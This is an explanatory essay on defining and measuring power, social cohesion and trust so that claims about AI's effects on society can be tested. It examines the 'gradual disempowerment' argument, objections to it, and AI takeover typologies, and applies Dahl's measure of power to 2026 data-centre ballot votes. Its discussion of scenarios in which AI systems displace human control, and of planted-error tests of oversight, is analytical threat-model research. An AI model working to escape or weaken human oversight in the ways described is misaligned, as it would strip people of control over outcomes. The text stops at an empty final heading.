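# Defining power, social cohesion and workforce engagement so that claims about AI can be tested

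## What a testable claim about society must specify

Power, social cohesion and workforce engagement are concepts from political science, sociology and organisational psychology that people now use to describe what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to a society. Power, in its most general sense, is the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes. Social cohesion is how well the members and groups of a society relate to each other, to its institutions and to the common good. Workforce engagement has several meanings, from having a job to feeling absorbed in one. Researchers measure these concepts with surveys, official statistics and composite indices, and two measures of the same concept can produce different results for the same country in the same year. Whether AI is changing any of them therefore depends partly on how the concept is defined.

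To be testable, the claim "AI is eroding human power" must specify whose power it means and what counts as a sign of that power. Suppose a city housing office starts using an AI system to draft its decisions on repairs. Officials used to alter about a third of the drafts that junior clerks wrote, and they now sign nearly all of the AI's drafts unchanged. Tenants get repairs sooner and win more of their appeals, and turnout at city elections stays the same. One careful observer concludes that the claim is true of this office because officials have stopped shaping its decisions. Another concludes that it is false because several thousand tenants now get outcomes they could not get before. More facts about the office will not settle the disagreement, because the observers already agree on the facts and differ over whose power the claim is about and what counts as a sign of it. The same disagreement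 can arise on a larger scale over gradual disempowerment, the claim that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

### From a word to a score

Social scientists handle this problem with operational definitions, which specify what observations count as more or less of the thing defined. A simple example is generalised trust, the belief that one can trust most people, including strangers.

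In everyday speech, trust can mean faith in a sister, the police or a bank. In a 2001 article on measurement, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier called this kind of loose family of meanings a "background concept", a term that Munck, Møller and Skaaning adopt in *Conceptualization and Measurement*. A researcher has to choose one meaning and spell it out, producing what Adcock and Collier call a systematised concept. For example, Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, define general trust as a belief about most people that holds even for those whom one does not know and who are socially unlike oneself. Any measure of general trust, so defined, must therefore capture whether it reaches strangers and crosses lines such as class or nationality.

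The next step is to choose an indicator, an observable quantity that researchers take as a sign of the concept. For trust, it is nearly always one survey question, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". *Content Validity of Conventional Questionnaire-based Measurement of Trust* (Bodor, Hegedüs and Grünhut, 2025) traces the question to a German election survey of 1948, and the large international surveys still ask it. The last step is to turn answers into scores. The question permits two answers, so a person's score is one or the other, and a country's score is the percentage who chose "most people can be trusted".

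A good measure should be reliable, which means that it gives the same result when someone repeats it. Bodor and colleagues asked 550 students at the University of Pécs in Hungary the trust question twice in a row with the same wording, first with a scale from 0 to 10 and then with the two fixed answers. The group results were similar, with 53.0% placing themselves at 6 or higher and 47.5% choosing the trusting answer. But individual students often answered inconsistently. Of those who chose the trusting answer, 49.4% had just placed themselves at 6 or higher, compared with 56.8% of those who chose the careful answer. By these figures, fewer than half of the students answered consistently, which is no better than chance. A result this poor may reflect a problem with this particular survey, which did not use a random sample. The students' answers on the 0-to-10 scales were more consistent with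 each other, as 73.1% of those who scored high on trust also scored high when asked whether most people try to be fair. Still, group results can be similar even when individuals answer inconsistently.

Stable answers may also record the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named for, and it is doubtful for the trust question. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked half of their respondents about "most people" and the other half about people in their local area, then asked all of them whom they had thought of. Many had thought of people they knew personally, and they reported much more trust than those who had pictured people in general. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, call this the radius problem: respondents differ in how wide a group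 they have in mind, which makes it risky to compare persons or countries. Kim and Kim, in *Defining and Measuring Generalized Trust*, found in survey experiments in the Netherlands, France and Japan that a question about strangers and the question about "most people" drew significantly different answers. If a country's trust score fell while AI spread, people might be trusting strangers less, or they might have begun to picture strangers where they used to picture neighbours.

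Researchers can check a new measure's validity statistically by testing whether it agrees with established measures of the same concept or reproduces a relationship that everyone already accepts. Munck and colleagues point out that both checks depend on those older measures or relationships, and are of little use where these are in doubt. They therefore first ask whether the indicators cover the full meaning of the concept, a question that no calculation on the data can answer.

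### Persons, societies and indices

A claim's level of analysis is the unit it applies to, such as a person, a firm or a whole society. An answer to the trust question describes one person, while a national percentage describes a population. Some properties exist only at one level. Average income is calculated from something each person has, but income inequality exists only between people. Munck and colleagues place social cohesion even further from the individual. They group it with national culture and political stability, as properties that researchers cannot obtain by adding up the same property in each member. Delhey, Dragolov and Boehnke (2023), in *Social Cohesion in International Comparison*, likewise hold that groups can be cohesive but individuals cannot. Yet most evidence on cohesion comes from questions to individuals, which is one reason they recommend adding administrative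 records or expert ratings.

Power raises the same difficulty. If every party to a lawsuit gets the same excellent AI adviser, each can argue better than before, but none gains an advantage over the others. A survey asking them whether they felt more capable in court would show a rise, but a comparison of the parties' relative strength would show no change.

Most social concepts need more than one indicator, and the indicators can relate to the concept in two different ways. In a reflective measure, one underlying quality produces all the indicators, roughly as an infection produces both a fever and a cough. The indicators should then rise and fall together, and dropping one doesn't change what the measure means. Munck and colleagues give the example of a modernisation index whose nine indicators, including the urban share of the population, life expectancy and radios per head, all track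 a common factor.

In a formative measure, the indicators make up the concept. By one common definition, representative government consists of contested elections and a broad right to vote. Many countries today have universal suffrage but little electoral competition, and in the past many had hard-fought elections in which few people could vote. The two parts need not rise and fall together, and an index that left one out would measure a different concept.

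A composite index combines several indicators into one number using chosen weights. It is formative when its parts are not expected to share a cause, and the choice of weights can then determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose someone measures citizens' power as *P* = *wE* + (1 − *w*)*D*, where *E* is influence through elections, *D* is control over daily affairs, both run from 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight on elections. If *E* falls by 10 points and *D* rises by 6, the index changes by −10*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − 16*w*. Measured power therefore falls if *w* is above 0.375 and rises if it is below. The data contain no information about the right weight, so only an argument about what power consists of can justify one.

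### Five questions to put to a claim

A testable claim about power or cohesion must specify whose power or cohesion is at issue, over what or in what, which indicator measures it, what baseline it is compared against, and what result would count against the claim. Specifying these five things is enough to turn a sentence like "AI is eroding human power" into one that evidence can contradict.

For the housing office, a testable claim might be that the share of repair decisions officials alter before signing will fall further over three years in offices that adopt AI drafting than in similar offices that do not. The claim concerns housing officials' power over repair decisions, and the share they alter is the indicator of that power. A fall no larger than the one in the other offices would refute the claim. The observer who cares about tenants can accept this claim and make another true one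 about repairs and appeals. The two claims are compatible, although they first appeared to contradict each other.

A testable claim must specify its baseline, meaning what a measurement is compared with. Suppose officials altered 33% of drafts in the year before the AI arrived and 5% three years later, a drop of 28 points from the past level. If the share was already falling by 8 points a year, the past trend would have brought it to 9%, leaving only 4 points to explain. If the share in similar offices without AI fell from 33% to 4% over the same period, there is no sign that AI contributed to the drop. All three comparisons use correct figures, but only the last two try to estimate what would have happened without AI, which a claim about AI's effect requires.

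A testable claim must also specify which results would count against it. If officials change fewer AI-written drafts, a critic can say that they have surrendered their judgment, and if they change more, the critic can say that they now spend their days correcting a machine's work. Either criticism might be right, but a critic who is ready to make whichever one fits the result has not yet made a claim that the office's records could test.

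### Why power and cohesion are harder than temperature

Physicists also had to choose an operational definition of temperature, but nobody's standing depends on which one they chose. The philosopher W. B. Gallie drew a similar contrast between two disputes about a painting. People who dispute whether it is painted in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean, and a closer look can settle the matter. People who dispute whether it is a work of art disagree about the proper use of the term itself. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), Gallie argued that for some concepts, such as democracy and art, such disputes never end, even though the parties argue reasonably and with real evidence.

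He required such a concept to be appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently in importance, and it must be open to unpredictable change. The parties must also know that others use the word differently and must defend their own use against them. He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the title belongs to whichever side plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction or swerve, and each group of supporters sincerely calls its own team the champions.

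Cohesion fits these conditions well. Calling a society cohesive is normally praise, and people rank the parts of cohesion differently. Some would put shared values ahead of tolerance of difference, and others would do the reverse. "Power" fits less easily because the word alone can describe a tyrant's power as well as a voter's. It becomes appraisive when the claim concerns power that people ought to have, as claims about "human power" and "disempowerment" usually do. The weights in a composite index also rank the parts of a concept. Someone who sets *w* at 0.5 is deciding how much elections matter compared with control over daily life, which is partly a value judgment.

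Gallie considered the objection that such disputants may be using one word for two different things. He answered that they share one concept if their rival versions all descend from an original that every side accepts as the model. "Power" may not pass this test. An official's discretion and a tenant's success in getting a roof mended may have no common model, in which case it is sensible to give them separate names.

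Social concepts are also easy to confuse with their causes and effects. Delhey and colleagues, for example, want research on cohesion to examine how well ethnic groups live together, and to leave the population's ethnic mix out of the definition because it is at most a condition that affects cohesion. They criticise one set of cohesion indicators for including wage regulation and employment protection. If someone used those indicators to test whether employment protection makes societies cohesive, part of any relationship they found would exist only because employment protection is already counted in the score. Similarly, if the definition of power includes having a paid job, every job lost to AI reduces power by definition, but that wouldn't show whether the people who lost those jobs have less influence over anything.

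Contested concepts can still be measured, provided researchers state which meaning they have chosen and why. Adcock and Collier separate disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. People may disagree indefinitely about whether trust in strangers is the kind of trust that matters most, but Sturgis and Smith could still gather evidence on whether the "most people" question captures trust in strangers. Munck and colleagues add that Gallie overstated the extent of disagreement even in his favourite cases. Research on democratisation has largely converged on a core meaning of democracy since the work of Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s and Robert Dahl in the 1970s.

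Once someone has stated a definition, others can judge how well a measure follows it. Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen proposed criteria for this in 2002, for data on democracy, and Delhey and colleagues adapted them for cohesion. The criteria do not address which definition is correct. A measure can fail by including attributes that do not belong in the definition or by leaving out some that do. It should draw on several indicators and more than one source, so that the bias of a single question or survey does not decide the result, and the way it condenses many indicators into a few numbers should be justified.

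Careful measures based on the same definition can still give different results. Several of the best-known measures of democracy start from Dahl's definition, and their scores correlate at between 0.85 and 0.92. But Munck and colleagues cite research showing that these measures are not truly interchangeable, perhaps because information is missing more often for poor countries and autocracies. Anyone who reports that democracy, or power, has declined should therefore name the measure as well as the definition.

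## How vague terms weaken the argument that AI erodes human influence

The best-known argument that AI will erode human influence comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the idea its name. They do not assume that any AI system seeks power or that AI improves in a sudden leap. On their account, people, companies and governments following ordinary incentives would be enough. The argument has six steps:

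1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, respond to human action and are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
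3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, for instance, and then use the new rules to grow wealthier.
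6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would probably become disempowered, or "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Eventually they might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. Government may work well, with less crime and better services, but elections no longer have much effect. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy as a whole is wealthy, and they live under laws they cannot understand. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America,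 whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

The relative form fits badly with the definition in the sixth step. Someone who owns shares and buys whatever they like can command resources. They count as disempowered only if the word "meaningfully" excludes this, and the paper gives no test for that word.

Of the five questions a testable claim must answer, the argument is clearest on what the influence is over, namely the economy, culture and the state. It does not specify whose influence is at stake, which of its many indicators would decide the matter, or what result would count against it. Its baseline is the present, but it includes no measurement of present influence.

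### Individuals, citizens and humanity

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how far a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". Their discussion of the state is about citizens losing influence over governments, but their conclusion is about humanity as a whole. Individuals, citizens and humanity can gain or lose influence separately. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies could stop listening to most of its citizens, while three hundred ministers and company owners direct the AI systems that run the country. The citizens would have lost influence, but humanity would not have, because humans would still make the decisions.

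Other papers apply "disempowerment" to particular groups or individuals. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI, restates the argument as the "gradual disempowerment of citizens" and compares the result to states that depend on oil revenue. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the term to one person in one situation, and treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. Evidence that chatbot users defer too much, or that voters have less influence than they did, would support one of these claims without showing that humanity is losing control.

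The most developed objection to the argument depends on this ambiguity. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that some people will still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. He doubts that those few would lose power too, since the dozens of people who control the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems still do what their developers intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration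 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that formal power need not remain real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in what the customs were and could spend the proceeds. Today's king has almost none of that power. In the same way, an AI-run economy might collect income in the names of human owners who have no say in how it is used. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power unnoticed. Charles I was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to others.

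Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as influence. If owning a company counts, human owners keep their influence for as long as the law recognises their shares. But if influence means being able to change what the company does, the evidence has to come from cases where owners tell its AI systems to do something the systems would not otherwise have done. Davidson's view predicts that such instructions will keep working, and Kulveit's reply implies that they will work less and less often, even while the owners keep their shares.

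"Misalignment" causes a similar problem. Davidson argued that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. Kulveit replied that this is false if "aligned" means doing roughly what the developer wants and approves, but true if it means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He suggested that both sides define the term more precisely.

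### A smaller share and a smaller ability

Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people's share of resources and decisions shrinks, although their living standards may not fall. They conclude that humanity "would lose the ability to direct economic resources toward their chosen ends". But a smaller share does not always reduce that ability. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct 90 of them. If output grows tenfold and people's share falls to 30%, they direct 300 units and can get more bread, medicine or schools.

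A falling share of resources is a sign of falling ability only where people compete with AI systems for the same thing. Land, for example, is in fixed supply. If people and AI-run firms spend the same fraction of their resources on it, people will get about 30% of the land for sale, down from 90%. Contests over policy work in much the same way, because a lobbying budget matters mostly in comparison with the other side's. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this kind of competition when they explain how relative disempowerment could become absolute, with AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. A claim about economic disempowerment would be much easier to test if it named the goods that people and AI systems compete for and left out total output.

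The same point applies to culture. If AI systems write most new novels, a reader who wants novels by humans may find as many as ever, while a novelist who hopes to shape what a whole country reads may find that much harder. The paper says this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but objects that it would leave people less able to steer culture. This claim concerns novelists, critics and others who try to change what people read and believe, so the evidence should be how often they succeed.

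*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things. When one party gains power over another, the other loses power. But one party can gain power to do things without taking it from anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may become rich while the patients also become able to do more. The usual arguments that AI systems will seek power concern this second kind, so they don't by themselves show that powerful AI would leave humans powerless. To show that, someone would also have to show that AI systems will use their abilities to control people, or will take things that people need.

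### Using AI and losing power

Many proposed signs of disempowerment only measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post from January 2026, argues that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they are not necessarily disempowered, and many will welcome the help. A programmer who specifies what a program must do, tests it and rejects bad versions may have more control over the result than before. A count of AI-written code would not distinguish this programmer from one who accepts whatever the AI writes without understanding it.

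The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to figures on adoption, and lists signs that would tell the two programmers apart. People may become less able to predict what a system will do, or may report that they feel disempowered. They may also approve AI decisions without checking them, which researchers can test by planting errors and seeing whether an overseer objects. Each sign has weaknesses. A prisoner can predict the daily routine without controlling it, and people can feel in control when they are not. Tests with planted errors seem strongest because they record what an overseer does.

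Handing over a task can increase a person's control over the things they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of what matters to it without directly controlling AI systems. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to distinguish AI that adds to human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence. Until they do, figures for AI adoption cannot show that people are losing power.

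### What would count against the claim

Poverty and repression would be evidence of absolute disempowerment, but prosperity would not be evidence against relative disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and "apparent prosperity" to accompany it and possibly hide it. Regular elections would not be evidence against it either, because democratic procedures "might persist formally but become less meaningful". They also warn of harms that people may be unable to recognise in advance. These claims could all be true, but together they make the argument compatible with almost any development.

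Some steps of the argument could still fail a test. The third step implies that institutions become less responsive as they rely less on people. Suppose researchers followed a hundred public agencies for ten years and found that those that automated most of their work changed decisions after citizens' objections just as often as similar agencies that kept their human staff. That would count against the third step, at least for agencies. The authors could reply that the government as a whole still depended on people as taxpayers and soldiers. To rule out this reply in advance, they would have to say how much automation should be enough to show an effect, but they list such thresholds among the things researchers still need to find out.

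The argument's baseline is also open to question. It assumes that today's systems are "fairly aligned", and *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, points out that every later step would need re-examination if this estimate were wrong. Commenting on a forum post by GideonF, a user named Davidmanheim wrote that "disempowerment" implies a loss of control that is "poorly defined". Legal protections and procedures already prevent a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy from reliably making a particular company switch off a data centre, so a critic could reasonably say that people never had the control that AI is supposed to take from them.

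David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said he leans towards seeing the process as a continuation of historical trends, in which technologies for processing information and modelling people already help to turn money into influence. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant. These two views need different tests. If Krueger is right, the past few decades should already show some erosion, and finding none would count against his view. The same finding would tell us little about Duvenaud's view, which concerns what will happen once AI can do nearly all human work.

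### What the proposed metrics can tell apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of metrics, but note that for many systems "we lack external reference points" for judging alignment. A useful metric would give different results depending on whether the argument or a rival account is right. In one rival account, Davidson's, a few people end up with the power. In another, people delegate work to AI and remain in charge.

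| Proposed metric | Change the argument predicts | Another explanation for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Falls | Human owners of capital gain |
| AI's share of national income | Rises | People use more AI, if the figure counts everything made with it |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Rise | Owners delegate but can still overrule |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Rises | People set the goals and check the results |
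| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Rises | Human owners of AI companies get richer |
| Share of popular content made by humans | Falls | People use AI to make more of what they want |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Rise | People gain company or advice without losing influence |
| Complexity of legislation | Rises | Law grows more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |
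| AI's role in law, policy and security | Grows | Officials delegate the drafting but still decide |
| Effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Falls | A small group of people captures the government |

Only two of these metrics could do much to distinguish the argument from its rivals, and only if researchers define them carefully. Kulveit and colleagues want to count AI's share of income separately from both labour and capital. If that category contained only income that no human owner can direct, a large rise would be evidence against Davidson's expectation that owners will keep control of the money. If it included all output produced with AI, it would measure AI adoption instead. The effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes is the only metric on the list that directly measures whether people get what they ask for, so it could show that citizens were losing influence even where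 AI had improved services. But it would fall just as far if a human elite took over the state, so it cannot show whether only ordinary citizens had lost power or all humans had.

The paper also proposes testing how well AI systems can persuade people, influence their emotions or invent ideologies. These tests would measure what an AI system could do to people's opinions, but a separate study would have to check whether it has done so. The paper's other suggestions include early warnings of feedback loops, analysis of AI's part in lobbying and studies of past technological change. These might help to test the fifth step, on how trouble spreads from one system to another.

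### Narrower definitions

Some definitions are partly less vague because they cover less. Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment that AI might cause. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is a loss of people's capacity to build good day-to-day lives, and disenfranchisement is a loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation. In the imagined housing office, tenants get repairs sooner, so they are less incapacitated than before. Whether the AI's part in the decisions amounts to domination depends on what makes power legitimate, and Bales stays mostly neutral on that. There is no disenfranchisement, because humanity's influence over civilisation hasn't changed.

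*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to exert any meaningful influence over "the state and direction of civilisation". Under this definition, a single effective human veto would show that the loss was not complete. GideonF therefore holds that fully automated organisations could run for any length of time without permanent disempowerment, so long as people could still cooperate to shut them down. But an unused veto is hard to interpret, because people may have no reason to use it or may fear being overtaken by competitors who never use theirs. A commenter also asked, "Direction of which civilization?" The definition does not settle whether people would be permanently disempowered if they governed their own societies and held plenty of resources but had no say over a much larger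 civilisation of AIs.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, defines AI's sociopolitical risks as risks to "collective self-determination", a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. This definition comes closer to something observable. Suppose a public consultation checks everyone's identity, so that each comment comes from a real person, but most people now use AI to write theirs. Officials used to treat a well-argued comment as a sign that its author cared and knew the subject, so they may now misjudge what the public wants.

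A month earlier, the same project's *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) had defined the capacity as a society's ability to "articulate its own interests" and realise them. A divided country whose parties state their interests clearly does well on this February definition, but it may do badly on the March one, which requires people to reach shared judgments. The February draft also describes gradual disempowerment as involving AI completely automating human labour, whereas the March draft refers to incremental automation. A country that had automated a third of its jobs could therefore be undergoing gradual disempowerment on the March description but not on the February one.

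*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents effective human agency as a number between 0, no meaningful agency, and 1, strong human influence. The paper states that the scale is not calibrated and does not settle how influence is distributed among people or which decisions remain open to challenge. An assessor could give 0.5 both to a society where everyone has moderate influence and to one where half the people have a great deal and the rest have none. The paper is more useful on permanence, because it treats the chance of permanently losing agency as a separate quantity. People can have little influence today and still be able to win it back. On this view, delegating decisions to AI is not enough to show that people are disempowered if they can still challenge those decisions, change the goals and replace the system.

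### The case for a loose term

A new danger may need a name before anyone can measure it. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by one of the authors of *Gradual Disempowerment* about a year after that paper appeared, reports that the term had entered the vocabulary of AI safety, had led to articles in the *Economist* and the *Guardian*, and tended to resonate more with outsiders than talk of rogue AI did. Researchers who disagree about indicators now at least share a topic, which is roughly what Adcock and Collier's "background concept" provides.

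Early precision can also direct attention to the wrong thing. If researchers had defined disempowerment in 2025 as a fall in labour's share of income, they might have overlooked institutions that stop listening to citizens who still have jobs. The tests with planted errors carry a similar risk. A researcher commenting on the post that suggested them warned that they would focus on failures that are "easy to operationalize" and miss the incentives that make oversight fail even where it could succeed. For example, an overseer may spot a bad decision and stay silent for fear of legal liability. One of the ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment treats metrics as part of the problem, because organisations that manage by numbers tend to limit human judgment and neglect whatever the numbers leave out.

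The same author admits that there is "still a lot of confusion" about the term, and that people have mixed up the concept with the argument for it. The ten readings range from companies that do not care about people to natural selection in favour of AI and the loss of human skills, so evidence for one need not support another. For example, a study might find that office workers think less critically when they rely on AI, but the author doubts that such deskilling necessarily leads to total disempowerment.

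In *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum writer worries that people use "gradual disempowerment" for any scenario in which humans slowly lose power, while readers take it to mean the specific argument of the 2025 paper. People may then overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them. Someone replied that there is no end to such clarification, since one person may think "gradual" means more than ten years and another may think five is enough, and that people can explain what they mean when confusion arises. The reply is a fair defence of using the term in conversation and in early research.

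This defence is weaker when people use the argument to support a policy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. The ownership restriction addresses the danger that all humans lose control of resources to AI systems. It would do little for citizens whose government answers only to a few rich company owners, and human oversight would not help them much either if those owners chose the overseers.

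## Defining power over decisions and beliefs

Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as unable to "command resources or influence outcomes". That phrase combines two ideas of power that can lead to opposite conclusions about who has it, since a town with little money can win a vote against a rich company. In November 2026 dozens of US towns voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. These votes are a good test case for the main definitions of power because much of the money, the results and some of the secret agreements are on public record.

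### The data-centre votes

On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ, and The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports at least 45 measures, but all show that the industry lost nearly everywhere.

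The measures varied in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in Ohio towns such as Piqua and Urbana, and bans elsewhere in the state on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so officials can ignore the results. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) treats all the industry's defeats as bans or halts, which overstates what the advisory votes did.

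The losing side had far more money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The sum covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the industry, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones.

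### Resources held and outcomes won

If power consists of the resources an actor controls, the industry was much more powerful than the voters. Researchers like this definition because they can count money, weapons or computer chips before a contest begins. But resources matter only if their owner can use them in that contest. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, called resources the "base" of power and described the base as inert until someone exploits it. Money that a company has committed to chips and leases cannot also pay for leaflets in Ohio. The 100-to-1 estimate is more relevant, but it is a national figure from one side of the dispute, and it does not show who spent what in any particular town. In Harwood, where the industry won its only victory, the man who led the campaign for the restriction told Bloomberg that the local chamber of commerce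 sent one mailer for each of his.

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", in the translation that Stead and Hobbs use in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. *Studying power*, from Who Rules America, uses a version with "even against the resistance of others". The difference matters when nobody resists. In Boyce, Louisiana, a state-created board approved a $3.6 billion data centre in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and many residents learned the details only afterwards. On a strict reading of "despite resistance", we can infer nothing about the company's power from the approval. On the "even against" reading, the company had power if it would have won approval even if residents had resisted.

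By Weber's definition the voters exercised power on 3 November, since they got their way in 40 contests against well-funded opposition. But they got their way over land in their own towns, and a company can build elsewhere. Applied Digital, the company building in Harwood, had first considered nearby Fargo and left after objecting to the city's fees. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites analysts who think that projects might move to other states. The amount of construction voters prevent is a better measure of their power over the industry as a whole. Local opposition stalled $130 billion of US projects in three months, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan summarises in *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (2026), although stalled projects may still go ahead.

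Another weakness of counting outcomes is that people can get what they want by luck. In *Power and luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss the suggestion that some people who seem powerful are only lucky, because things turn out as they wish without their trying. A homeowner in Piqua who never voted may be delighted with the ban, but that does not show that the homeowner has any power. To separate power from luck, a researcher has to ask what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

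### Dahl's formula

Dahl put that question at the centre of his definition. A has power over B, he proposed, to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He turned this into a measure, *M*, of the amount of A's power:

*M* = P(B does *x* | A acts) − P(B does *x* | A does not act)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. When the chances are the same either way, *M* is 0 and there is no power. *M* can also be negative. If a son always goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home, *M* is −1.

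Dahl thought that a statement like "the President has power over Congress" is not very informative without the base of that power, the means by which the President uses it, its amount and its scope (the responses it can bring about). For A to have power over B, he also required A's action to come before B's response. A company president whose new policies are always obeyed immediately may look powerful, but less so if the head of sales proposed each policy first.

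The formula can be applied to the November votes by letting A be the industry, its action be campaigning, and *x* be a town's rejection of a restriction. The industry won one of the 41 contests, so if it campaigned in all of them, the first probability is estimated at about 0.024. The second is unknown but cannot be less than zero, so the estimate of the industry's power over these results cannot exceed 0.024. The same campaign could still have a larger effect on individual votes. If *x* is instead one person's vote against a restriction, and campaigning raised the share of such votes from 15% to 23%, *M* would be 0.08, more than three times as high, even though the industry still lost.

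Estimating *M* properly would require a comparison with similar towns where the industry did not campaign. A simple comparison of towns with and without campaigns would mislead, because companies have more reason to spend where they want to build or expect a close vote. The 41 towns are also not typical, because they held a vote after someone there felt strongly enough to ask for one.

Measuring the voters' power over companies requires a different calculation, in which *x* is that a company does not build. Researchers cannot get either probability from the election results. They would have to follow planned projects for several years in towns with binding restrictions, towns with advisory votes and towns with no vote. Political scientists who study policy responsiveness ask a similar question about whole governments.

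How much power Harwood's voters had depends on *x*. They rejected the measure by about 325 to 105, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report that relays Business Insider's coverage. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings only for large future projects, and would not have affected the data centre already under construction. If *x* is the halting of that data centre, the voters had zero power over it through this measure.

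Dahl's definition can also give a different result from other formal definitions. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist William Riker compares it with the idea that power is the ability to restrict the range of possible outcomes. On that definition, a town that bans data centres has power even if no company ever wanted to build one there, because the ban restricts what can happen. Dahl's *M* would be zero in that case, because no company would have behaved differently without the ban.

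Dahl expected practical measures to diverge from one another, and his own research provided an example. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the senator's own vote as a proxy. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who guesses the winning side and votes with it scores highly while influencing nobody. Politicians who publicly opposed data centres in 2026 pose the same problem, since many may have followed their voters rather than led them.

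### What never reaches the ballot

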